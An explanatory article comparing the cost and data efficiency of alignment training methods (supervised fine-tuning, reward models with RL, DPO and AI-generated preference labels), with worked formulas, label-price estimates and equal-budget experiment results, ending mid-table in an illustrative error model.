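# Cost and data efficiency of alignment methods: human feedback, self-generated data and reward models compared

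## What alignment data is and where it comes from

Alignment training changes a language model that already produces fluent text so that it behaves as its developers intend. The training data consists of example answers for the model to imitate, judgements about which of two answers is better, and sometimes text that explains the behaviour the developers want. People, another language model, or the model being trained can supply any of these. These sources can differ in price by a factor of a hundred and also in how much a model learns from each item, so the cheapest source per item is not always the best value.

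### From predicting text to answering a question

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush and then kept going, as it was trained to do, with text about executive orders, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had alignment training, answered in two sentences and stopped. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

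Suppose a user writes that they have had a headache for three days and asks whether to see a doctor. A base model may well continue with another forum post instead of a reply. Now compare two actual replies. Answer A asks about fever, a stiff neck, changes in vision and any recent blow to the head, tells the user to get medical care promptly if any of these apply, and suggests an appointment if the pain continues. Answer B says headaches always pass and recommends more painkillers. Both are fluent and on topic. Pretraining makes A more likely than B only to the extent that replies like A are more common in the training text.

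The most direct remedy is to write out Answer A and train the model on it. A prompt with an example answer is a demonstration, and training a model to reproduce demonstrations token by token is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The objective is the same as in pretraining, on better text. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y_1 to y_n, SFT raises

log P(y | x) = log P(y_1 | x) + log P(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log P(y_n | x, y_1 … y_(n−1))

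Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe the usual implementation in *Foundations of Large Language Models*. The model processes the prompt and answer as one sequence, but the training code sets the loss on the prompt to zero, so the model learns to write only the answer. A 150-token Answer A therefore gives 150 small corrections, one for each token.

SFT has two drawbacks that matter for a budget. First, somebody has to write a good answer, and the headache question needs somebody with medical knowledge. Second, the model is trained only on good answers, so it learns what A looks like but not that B is worse, or why.

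### Judging instead of writing

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for which is better. Choosing the better of two answers takes less effort than writing one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and this is much of the reason the field moved towards them.

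The labels are noisy. The contractors who worked for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and they had passed a screening test. A common way to turn such labels into something a training algorithm can use is to build a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The developer takes a language model, removes the layer that predicts the next token, and puts in its place a layer that outputs one number. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model then connects scores to choices. If the two answers have scores r_A and r_B,

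P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose the reward model gives Answer A a score of 2.0 and Answer B a score of 0.8. Then r_B − r_A is −1.2, exp(−1.2) is about 0.30, and the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is 1/1.30, or 77%. Scores of 12.0 and 10.8 would give the same 77%, because only the difference between the scores matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed choice. In this example, it is 0.26 if the labeller picked A and 1.46 if the labeller picked B.

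Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied its training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another at roughly the same rate.

The reward model learns from pairs, but it can then score one answer on its own, and this makes reinforcement learning (RL) possible. The model in training writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Answers sampled in this way from the model's current state are called on-policy data. The quantity that training maximises, averaged over prompts and answers, is

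r(x, y) − β · log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where r is the reward, π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a frozen copy from before RL began. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting away from that copy, and β sets its strength. Without it the model can wander into text unlike anything the reward model learned from, where the scores mean little. (Training too hard against an imperfect reward is called overoptimization, and a later section deals with it.)

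The RL stage saves labelling costs because it needs prompts but no new labels. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations and 33,000 for human rankings, then ran RL on another 31,000 that no person had labelled. The drawback is that RL requires several models. Xiao and Zhu count four in the standard setup: the model being trained, the frozen reference model, the reward model, and a model that estimates how much reward to expect.

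### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result: for any reward function, the model that best satisfies the RL objective above has the form

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) would be very expensive, since it involves a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. What is left is a loss that contains nothing except the probabilities of two language models:

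L_DPO = −E [ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

- x is the prompt, y_w the answer the judge preferred, and y_l the answer the judge rejected.
- π_θ is the model in training and π_ref the frozen starting copy, usually the model after SFT.
- β controls how far the model may move from that copy.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula again.
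- E is the average over all preference pairs in the dataset.

For the headache pair with β at 0.1, the two models are identical when training starts, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance of preferring A is 50%. Suppose that after some training, Answer A's log-probability has risen by 5 relative to the frozen copy and Answer B's has fallen by 7. The bracket is then 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, and the implied chance is 77%, the same as the reward model gave for a gap of 1.2. The language model has become its own reward model, hence the paper's subtitle. Each update pushes A's probability up and B's down, with a larger push for pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

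In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and never samples new answers from the model. This keeps compute costs low, but the model gets no feedback on the answers it learns to write during training.

### Writer, judge and use

Every alignment method involves separate decisions about who writes the answers, who judges them, and how to use the judgements. People often confuse these decisions, and the term "human feedback" adds to the confusion. It covers preference labels, ratings and corrections from people, but a model usually wrote the text they judge. In Ouyang et al., for example, contractors wrote the demonstrations, but the answers they ranked came from versions of the model. Synthetic data is training data that any AI model has written or labelled. Self-generated data is synthetic data produced by the model being trained or an earlier version of it.

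For some tasks, such as mathematics problems, a program can check the answer, and laboratories now do a good deal of RL using only those checks. Nobody has such a checker for the headache question, so the signal has to come from a person or an LLM judge. An LLM judge is a language model prompted with the conversation, the candidate answers and the criteria, and asked for a score or a ranking. Its judgements are called AI feedback. LLM judges tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt, among other known quirks. To counter this, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, asked their judge about each pair of answers 32 times, in random order, and took the majority vote. On helpfulness questions, 91.9% of the individual votes matched the majority. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not whether it agrees with people. Banerjee and colleagues tested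 that separately for the judge they used to grade the finished models.

A developer can feed the judgements straight into DPO, train a reward model on them, or use them to filter the model's answers. In filtering, the developer has the model write, say, eight answers to the headache question, keeps the one that scores best and adds it to the SFT data as a demonstration. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and describes it as the most basic technique in the family. A reward model is therefore built from human or AI feedback and is not an alternative to it.

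The main recipes fit into a table by these choices.

| Recipe | Who writes the answers | Who judges them | What the judgements become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback with a reward model (InstructGPT) | People write demonstrations; the model writes the answers for comparison | People | A reward model, then RL |
| AI feedback (Constitutional AI, RL stage) | The model in training | A language model that applies written principles | A reward model, then RL |
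| Self-revision against written principles (Constitutional AI, supervised stage) | An earlier version of the model, which drafts and then rewrites | The same model, as critic | Revised answers for SFT |
| Self-grading (self-rewarding models) | The model in training | The same model, as LLM judge | A new DPO dataset in each round |

Learning from human comparisons goes back at least to 2017, when researchers tested it on Atari games. For general-purpose assistants, the turning point was InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2022. Their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training.

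At the end of the same year, Anthropic replaced part of the human labelling. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote down about ten principles and had a model apply them. In one example, a user wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then, on instruction, criticises its reply as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and finally rewrites it to advise against the idea. The rewritten reply becomes a demonstration. In the RL stage, a model chose between pairs of answers according to a principle. These AI labels covered only harmlessness. Humans still labelled helpfulness, and the reward model was trained on both kinds of label.

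DPO followed in May 2023, but by Lambert's account the models that made it well known came only that autumn, after developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) then described a model that writes several answers, grades them itself, trains on the resulting pairs with DPO, and repeats the process. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classes this repeated form of DPO as on-policy because each round uses fresh answers.

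### Result per dollar and result per label

Cost efficiency is the improvement a developer gets per dollar, and data efficiency is the improvement per label or token of training data. A common measure of improvement is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer.

Cost efficiency and data efficiency can favour different kinds of data. Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models of seven to eight billion parameters on either human or synthetic preference pairs. A human pair cost an estimated $1.30, and a synthetic helpfulness pair about one cent. A budget of $1,000 buys 769 human pairs, which left the models close to where they had started, or some 98,000 synthetic pairs, well past the point where win rates levelled off. Synthetic data was therefore much more effective per dollar. But 10,000 human pairs, costing $13,000, gave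 two of the three models a higher win rate than any amount of synthetic data had. For those two models, human data was more effective per pair, since 10,000 human pairs beat a synthetic set nearly ten times as large. For the third model, Olmo-3-7B, even 10,000 human pairs fell short of the best synthetic result.

"Per label" is also an imprecise unit. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeller rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so counting pairs gives a total between six and 36 times as large as counting rankings. The pairs within a ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass (it fitted its training pairs at the expense of new ones), and they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together.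 Counting demonstrations is similarly imprecise, since a long answer contains far more tokens than a short one and takes longer to write.

The two datasets that Banerjee and colleagues compared also differ in more than who judged the answers. In the synthetic set, one small model wrote the conversations and both candidate answers, and a second model picked the winner. The human set had different prompts and answers as well as human labels. The advantage of the human pairs may therefore come partly from who wrote the text, so it cannot be attributed entirely to the people who judged it.

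## What a training label costs and what it is worth

The $1.30 human preference pair and the one-cent synthetic pair in the last section's example are both estimates, and both leave things out. A full price has five parts: writing the answers, judging them, checking the judgements (quality control), drawing up written guidelines for the judges, and the computing time to train on the result. For a batch of n labels,

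cost per usable label = (writing + judging + checking) / share kept + guidelines / n + training compute

The share kept is the fraction of labels that pass quality control. Guidelines cost the same no matter how many labels are collected, so they add a lot to the cost per label in a set of 500 and very little in a set of 50,000.

Quality control can more than double the price of a label. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, paid 41 crowdworkers to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant one person, several people or people in general. Counting all the work, 100 labels cost $40.98. Hartmann had to pay everyone but kept the work of only 18 people, so 100 usable labels cost $93.33. The screening removed anyone who scored below chance on the attention checks, and then the weaker half of the rest. A more lenient rule would have given a lower price and worse labels.

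Hartmann also hired local linguistics students, at $68.75 per 100 labels. They were right 80.8% of the time, against 68.5% for the crowdworkers, though with only seven students the difference was not statistically significant. The students cost less per usable label, but the crowdworkers cost less per correct label, at $59.82 per 100 against $85.13. The cost per correct label makes the crowdworkers look better than it should, because it counts a wrong label only as wasted money. In training, nobody knows which labels are wrong, so the model learns from all of them.

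Guidelines may need more than one draft. Hartmann gave every annotator a 250-word explanation and ten example items, but the annotators' comments still showed that the explanation treated words like "everyone" inconsistently. None of the general price estimates below includes the work of writing and revising guidelines.

### Human labels

Banerjee and colleagues took their $1.30 from an older project at Anthropic. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to provoke an AI assistant into harmful replies, and put their total pay at no less than $60,000. They collected 38,961 conversations, but the public release has roughly 45,000. Dividing $60,000 by each count gives $1.54 and $1.33 per conversation, and Banerjee and colleagues chose a round figure near the low end.

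That division gives the cost per conversation, however, not per comparison. Each worker wrote the user's messages, chose between two replies at every turn, and rated the outcome at the end. Most conversations ran for one to four turns. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about four comparisons per conversation in closely related data from the same company. At that rate, a single comparison cost 33 to 39 cents. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that including engineering time and computing would raise the total at least tenfold, to about $15 a conversation. Banerjee and colleagues checked that their conclusions held for any price from $1.00 to $1.60, but the real uncertainty is much wider.

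Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, put the cost of a human label at $0.50 to $1.00. The ends of that range match prices in *Dynabench* (2021), a paper about collecting test data. *Dynabench* lists costs of about $0.50, $0.64 and $1.00 per example for three older datasets, which the makers of those datasets shared privately. Those costs cover writing and validating pairs of short texts, each labelled for whether one text follows from the other. Comparing two long replies about a headache is a different task, so the closeness of this range to $1.30 is weak evidence for either number.

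Actual spending is more informative, and it indicates that the wage for an ordinary crowd comparison is probably nearer 40 cents than $1.30, before quality control. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) paid $720 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for 2,000 comparisons of summaries and chat answers, using two annotators. That is 36 cents a comparison, very near the reworked Anthropic figure. At that rate, the 10,000 human pairs that Banerjee and colleagues priced at $13,000 would cost $3,600. Simpler work costs less. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $0.083 per label for deciding whether a TikTok comment was hateful, at £9 an hour, or about 25 seconds a comment.

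### Expert labels

A crowdworker may not know whether Answer B's advice about painkillers is dangerous, so developers have to pay experts to judge questions like that. Several recent papers give hourly rates for legal expertise, which vary widely. *LexPilot* (2026) paid Chinese legal experts with master's degrees $15 an hour and undergraduates $7. *DLawBench* (2026) paid people able to review Chinese or English legal material about $25 to $40 an hour for annotation and $40 to $60 for expert validation. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) valued practising attorneys' time at $125 an hour if they came through the data company Snorkel AI and $1,000 an hour if they worked at large US law firms.

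The price of a label depends on the hourly rate and how long the label takes. The 51 lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.92 minutes to choose between two pieces of legal work, which comes to $4 at the lower rate and $32 at the higher. Scoring a single piece against a list of criteria took 4.73 minutes, or about $10 and $79. The full collection of 3,069 judgements took 242 hours and had an estimated value of $48,500, just under $16 per judgement. These figures estimate what the lawyers' time was worth rather than what they were paid, since many of them worked for free.

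Writing an example costs more than judging one at any hourly rate. In *LexPilot*, two experts each spent 15 hours reviewing 800 client questions, at about 28 cents a review. They then spent seven hours each drafting 72 such questions, which is about $2.90 a question if they divided the drafting between them. Questions with full reference answers cost even more. *PLawBench* (2026) reports that each one took an average of three hours and cost more than 100 yuan (roughly $14) in labour. Three hours of a US attorney's time at $125 an hour would cost $375. An expert demonstration can therefore cost about a hundred times as much as an expert comparison.

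### AI labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that AI preference labels were ten times cheaper than human ones. They priced a human label at 67 cents, using Google Cloud's per-word list price for classification work, and an AI label at 6 cents, the cost of having GPT-4 read each pair of summaries twice, once in each order. Both prices date from 2023, and the AI price has since fallen sharply. Bansal and colleagues spent $100 on about 50,000 comparisons by ChatGPT, or a fifth of a cent each. The GPT-5.2 labels in the TikTok study cost a tenth of a cent each.

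Banerjee and colleagues published complete token counts for their synthetic data, so we can see where the money went. These are the costs for the helpfulness dataset, with prices per million tokens.

| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the conversations and both answers (8B model) | 273.42 million at $0.05 | 23.66 million at $0.08 | $15.56 |
| Judging 105,882 pairs, 32 votes each (32B model) | 957.73 million at $0.29 | 1,313.43 million at $0.59 | $1,052.67 |

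Judging accounted for 98.5% of the cost. Each pair received 32 votes, for a total of about 3.4 million votes at $0.0003 each. An average vote used 283 input tokens and 388 output tokens. Output tokens cost twice as much as input tokens, so the judge's output accounts for nearly three-quarters of the judging cost. The researchers dropped 754 tied pairs, leaving 105,128 at $0.0102 each. Pairs of summaries cost $0.0194 each because each vote used about twice as many tokens.

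With a single vote per pair, the whole dataset would have cost about $48, or $0.0005 a pair. Using 32 votes instead multiplied the price by more than 20 and changed only about 8% of the labels. A few votes, split evenly between the two orders, would probably have given most of the benefit. The familiar cost ratio of 130 to one between human and synthetic pairs therefore depends partly on the number of votes. With one vote per pair and human labels at $1.30, it would be nearly 3,000 to one, and with 32 votes and human labels at 36 cents, it would be 35 to one.

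The token prices come from one provider's July 2026 list, which has since changed. No provider hosted the model that wrote the conversations, so the researchers used the rate for another model of the same size. A stronger model would cost more, but a tenfold rise in the cost of writing the conversations would add only 13% to the total.

### Training compute

Wang and colleagues timed their own training runs and used cloud prices to calculate the cost of compute. It ranged from $0.00002 per example for SFT on a one-billion-parameter model to $0.0003 for DPO on an eight-billion-parameter model. Even the higher figure is negligible compared with 50 cents for a human label, and it is about 34 times smaller than the $0.0102 cost of a synthetic pair. But it is about 60% of the $0.0005 cost of a pair with one vote.

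These figures apply to cheap training. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and RL adds the expense of sampling and scoring new answers. The figures also cover only one run, with settings already known to work. Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 GPU-hours across all their experiments, while their two synthetic datasets together cost $3,193. At any rental price above 33 cents per GPU-hour, they would have spent more on computing than on synthetic data. A developer who has to search for good settings can expect something similar, plus the cost of testing the results.

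### What a noisy label is worth

How often labellers agree gives a rough way to compare cheap labels that are often wrong with expensive labels that are usually right.

Suppose that every pair has one right answer, and that each labeller picks the wrong one with probability e, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a = (1 − e)² + e²

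Next, count a vote for the better answer as +1 and a vote for the worse one as −1. A perfect labeller averages +1, and a labeller with error rate e averages (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. Training a reward model largely means picking out faint patterns across many pairs, for instance that replies which ask about fever tend to win. Labelling errors shrink such a pattern by the factor 1 − 2e, but the random scatter from pair to pair stays about as large. Since the random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels, it takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² noisy labels to do the work of one clean label. A noisy label is therefore worth (1 − 2e)² of a clean one, and multiplying out gives

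(1 − 2e)² = 1 − 4e + 4e² = 2a − 1

The agreement rate is therefore enough to estimate a label's value, without knowing the error rate e. As a rule of thumb, a label at 63% agreement is worth 2 × 0.63 − 1 = 0.26 of a clean one, so a $1.30 label costs $5 per clean equivalent. The implied error rate is 24.5%. Shannon's measure of information, applied to how much one vote reveals about the right answer to a single pair, gives a value of 0.20 and a cost of $6.60 per clean equivalent.

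Small gains in agreement are worth a lot on this scale. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. Agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. The table converts these rates and two others at a notional $1.30 a label.

| Labels | Agreement | Worth of one label | Cost per clean equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
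| *Safe RLHF*, one overall question | 61.65% | 0.23 | $5.58 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | 66.53% | 0.33 | $3.93 |
| Bansal and colleagues, average of two tasks | 67.5% | 0.35 | $3.71 |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | 69.00% | 0.38 | $3.42 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, screened contractors | 72.6% | 0.45 | $2.88 |

A clearer question made a helpfulness label worth about 60% more, but asking two questions about each pair takes longer than asking one.

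The formula assumes equal error rates, and the cost estimate depends heavily on that assumption. The 63% is the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, though Banerjee and colleagues cite it as agreement between annotators. If two groups have error rates e₁ and e₂, their agreement rate a satisfies 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37% and a label would be worth 0.26², or 0.07. The cost per clean equivalent would then be $19, compared with $5 if the error rates were equal.

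The two-rate version also puts a value on AI labels. Bansal and colleagues found 67.5% agreement between humans and 66.5% between humans and ChatGPT. If the errors are independent, a human label there is worth 0.35 and a ChatGPT label 0.31. The AI label costs less than a hundredth as much, and correcting for noise hardly narrows the gap. (What each source does to win rates at equal budgets is the subject of the next section.)

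Expert labels can also be noisy when the answers are hard to tell apart, even at a high hourly rate. In *JudgmentBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each piece of legal work to one of three standards, and lawyers preferred the piece written to the higher standard in 66.9% of comparisons. If that piece was always the better one, the lawyers were wrong 33% of the time, so a $4 label was worth 0.11 of a clean label, and the equivalent of one clean label cost $35. That error rate is probably too high, since a model told to write an excellent memo may not produce one.

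### Where the formula fails

Measuring agreement takes more data than people usually collect. In Banerjee et al., two authors labelled the same 50 helpfulness comparisons and agreed on 80%, which makes a label worth 0.60. But the margin of error on that 80% is about 11 points either way, so the worth could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.82. Even with 500 comparisons labelled twice, the worth is uncertain by about 0.08 either way.

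A larger sample does not correct shared bias. If labellers make the same mistakes, they agree more often, and the formula counts that agreement as accuracy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five LLM judges with two people on 30 pairs in which one answer used markdown formatting and the other plain prose. The people chose markdown 57% of the time, and four of the judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. Two judges that each pick markdown 97% of the time must agree on at least 94% of pairs, so the formula would give their labels a value of 0.88 or more, even if formatting had nothing to do with quality. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but the 40-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. Taking 32 votes from one model, as Banerjee and colleagues did, removes its random errors but not its biases.

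People share biases too. Yang and colleagues reversed which of the two answers was longer in 300 comparisons, had lawyers repeat them, and estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better work was associated with its length. Some of this may be sound judgement, since careful legal analysis runs longer. But if some of it is a bias that a language model shares, agreement between humans and AI also overstates the labels' value.

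The assumption of one right answer fails when people want different things. In the conference talk *The Limits of Preferences*, Pyatkin argued that annotators often disagree because they hold different viewpoints, not because someone has made an error. Suppose 70% of people prefer a cautious reply to the headache question, 30% prefer a brief one, and everyone reports their preference accurately. Two people then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The formula gives each label a worth of 0.16 and a price of $8 per clean equivalent, even though no label is wrong. Better-paid labellers would not raise agreement. Stricter guidelines would, by telling the 30% to vote against their own preference, but the developer would then be paying for labels that no longer show that users are divided.

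## Human or AI preference labels for the same money

Agreement rates give a rough estimate of a label's value, but a better test is to train some models on human labels and others on AI labels, then compare the results. One experiment did this by giving human and AI labellers the same pairs, and a later one gave them the same budget.

### The same pairs, labelled twice

In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. They used existing sets of human comparisons, with about 92,000 pairs for summaries and more than 40,000 for each dialogue task. For each task, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels for the same pairs from PaLM 2 L, a large Google language model. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS, with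 RL. The prompts, answers and number of labels stayed the same, and people judged the finished models.

| Verdict of human raters | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the SFT model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the SFT model | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The gaps in the first two rows could be due to chance. When raters compared the two models directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness. Only the harmlessness gap was statistically significant, and it favoured the AI labels. Both kinds of training made the summaries about a quarter longer, which raters tend to like. When Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates over SFT for summaries of equal length, they fell to 59% for AI labels and 61% for human labels. Length therefore explains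 some of the improvement over SFT, but the two kinds of labels still performed about equally.

The tie is a little surprising because the reward models were not equally accurate. The one trained on human labels correctly predicted held-out human choices about helpfulness 76.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the one trained on AI labels. However, the human-label model had an advantage because its training labels came from the same pool of people as the test labels. Some of its extra accuracy may have come from fitting those people's habits, which would do little to improve the finished model.

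At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated, 92,000 human labels would cost about $62,000 and the AI labels about $5,500, so AI labels gave the same result for less than a tenth of the money. But the experiment used plenty of both kinds of label, so it doesn't show which would work better for a developer with only $500 to spend.

### The same budget

Banerjee and colleagues instead compared human and synthetic data at equal budgets, where $100 bought either 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs. They trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, first with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO on the pairs. Budgets ranged from $100 to $1,000 for both sources, with an extra $13,000 tier for human data. They measured the win rate against the test set's reference answers on 2,048 prompts, with the open model gpt-oss-20b as judge. They ran every configuration twice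 on different samples, and the curves had the same shape both times.

Synthetic data produced most of its helpfulness gain within the first few hundred dollars. After that, the win rate levelled off for Llama and Qwen and fell for Olmo, from 0.876 to 0.794 at the $1,000 tier. Over the same step, the share of Olmo's answers that stopped in mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The best human source was HelpSteer3, a 2025 dataset in which annotators compared assistant replies under written guidelines. At $13,000, it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models, Llama and Qwen. There was no tier between $1,000 and $13,000, so the human and synthetic curves could cross anywhere from 769 to 10,000 human pairs.

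Human data never caught up on summarisation. Llama reached 0.72 with synthetic pairs and 0.59 with $13,000 of human ones. Qwen could already summarise fairly well before training, and a small purchase of human data made it worse:

| Human summary pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.41 |
| 230 | $300 | 0.20 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 0.42 |
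| 10,000 | $13,000 | 0.52 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 0.53 |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a small dataset damages a skill the model already has, and that improving the skill takes more data. Llama and Olmo started near zero on this task, so they had little existing skill to damage.

The researchers also split $13,000 between the two sources, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that even the 99% split on helpfulness contained more of them than human pairs. The mixtures' average win rate was nearly always below that of the better single source. For Llama on summaries, every mixture scored between 0.52 and 0.56, worse than either source alone. Lee and colleagues had also trained one reward model on both kinds of label. It gave a 71% win rate over the SFT model, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.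 Both experiments pooled the data rather than using AI labels first and human labels afterwards, which Lee and colleagues list as an option.

Training on one human dataset, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), lowered all three models' win rates below their untrained levels. Its labels come from Reddit votes, with a comment counted as better if it outscored an earlier comment on the same post. Banerjee and colleagues had already restricted the data to four question-and-answer forums, kept only pairs where one comment had more than twice the other's score, and allowed one pair per post. They mostly blame the votes, which reflect humour and early visibility as well as helpfulness. But Lee and colleagues had found no meaningful gain over SFT on the same dataset from either human or AI labels once they corrected for length. This suggests that the comments themselves are probably part of the problem,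 because they are poor examples of an assistant's replies.

### What the equal-budget result leaves open

Lee and colleagues changed little besides the labeller. Banerjee and colleagues' two datasets also differed in their prompts and answers, which matters most for summarisation. The human-labelled summaries date from 2020, while the synthetic ones came from a much newer model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT. Training began with SFT on the preferred answers, so better-written summaries would have improved the model even if the labels had been random.

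The age of the answers matters less for helpfulness, because HelpSteer3 is recent. But the synthetic data may have had an advantage because it resembled the test. The researchers modelled their synthetic conversations on Anthropic's helpfulness data and filtered them to a similar length, about 180 tokens on average, and the test prompts also came from Anthropic's data. HelpSteer3 conversations average 1,052 tokens. Resemblance cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Anthropic's own human-labelled data resembles the test most closely and did worse than HelpSteer3. A clean experiment would be to pay people to label a sample of the synthetic pairs, then train separately on the human and AI labels. Ten thousand human labels would cost $13,000 at the researchers' price.

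The scoring raises a separate doubt, since a language model might simply favour text that resembles a language model's. To check, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons per task themselves:

| Who agreed with whom | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| The two researchers with each other | 80% | 60% |
| The judge with the first researcher | 72% | 78% |
| The judge with the second researcher | 76% | 66% |
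| The judge with a second, larger judge | 84% | 66% |

For helpfulness, this is reasonable support. For summarisation, people agreed with each other 60% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance, so their ratings cannot confirm much about the judge. The summarisation judge also had unusual instructions to put format and conciseness ahead of coverage and accuracy, and to rule against any summary longer than the post. The models trained on human data wrote summaries averaging 213 tokens, against 92 for those trained on synthetic data, so they may have lost under this rule where an ordinary reader would have preferred them. Lee and colleagues provide some reassurance, because they used human raters and still found AI labels as good as human ones.

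The $1.30 price for human labeling is an estimate, and the evidence in the last section supports a figure closer to 36 cents. At 36 cents, the helpfulness curves would cross between $280 and $3,600 instead of between $1,000 and $13,000, so a developer with $2,000 could reasonably choose either source. A lower price would not change the conclusion for summaries, because even 12,000 human pairs did not match the synthetic result.

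The models that wrote and judged the synthetic data were also small, and Banerjee and colleagues say a stronger generator might raise the ceiling. A stronger judge might too, since agreement with human labels in Lee and colleagues' summarisation data rose from 62.7% for the smallest PaLM 2 model to 78.0% for the largest. Both PaLM 2 models are old, and nobody has yet repeated the equal-budget experiment with the best current models.

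### Why the curves might cross

A simple model reproduces the main shape of the helpfulness result. The numbers in it are an illustration, not measurements.

Suppose that a developer wants to learn from labels how strongly people favour replies that ask about fever. Each label is a vote of +1 or −1. A single vote scatters around the true average by an amount s, and averaging n votes cuts the squared error to s²/n. A budget of B dollars buys B/c votes at price c. Human votes have no other error in this model. AI votes also have a bias b, a fixed gap between what the judge prefers and what people prefer, which does not shrink however many votes the developer buys. The squared errors are then

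human error = s² · c_h / B

AI error = b² + s² · c_a / B

where c_h and c_a are the prices of a human and an AI label. Setting the two equal and solving for B gives the budget at which human labels become the better purchase:

B = s² (c_h − c_a) / b²

With s = 1, prices of $1.30 and $0.01, and b = 0.01, the errors cross at 1.29 / 0.0001 = $12,900. With b = 0.02, they cross at $3,225. The table shows the errors for b = 0.01, in ten-thousandths.

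| Budget | Human error | AI error |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 130 | 2.0 |
| $400 | 32.5 | 1.25 |
| $1,000 | 13 | 1.1 |
| $13,000 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

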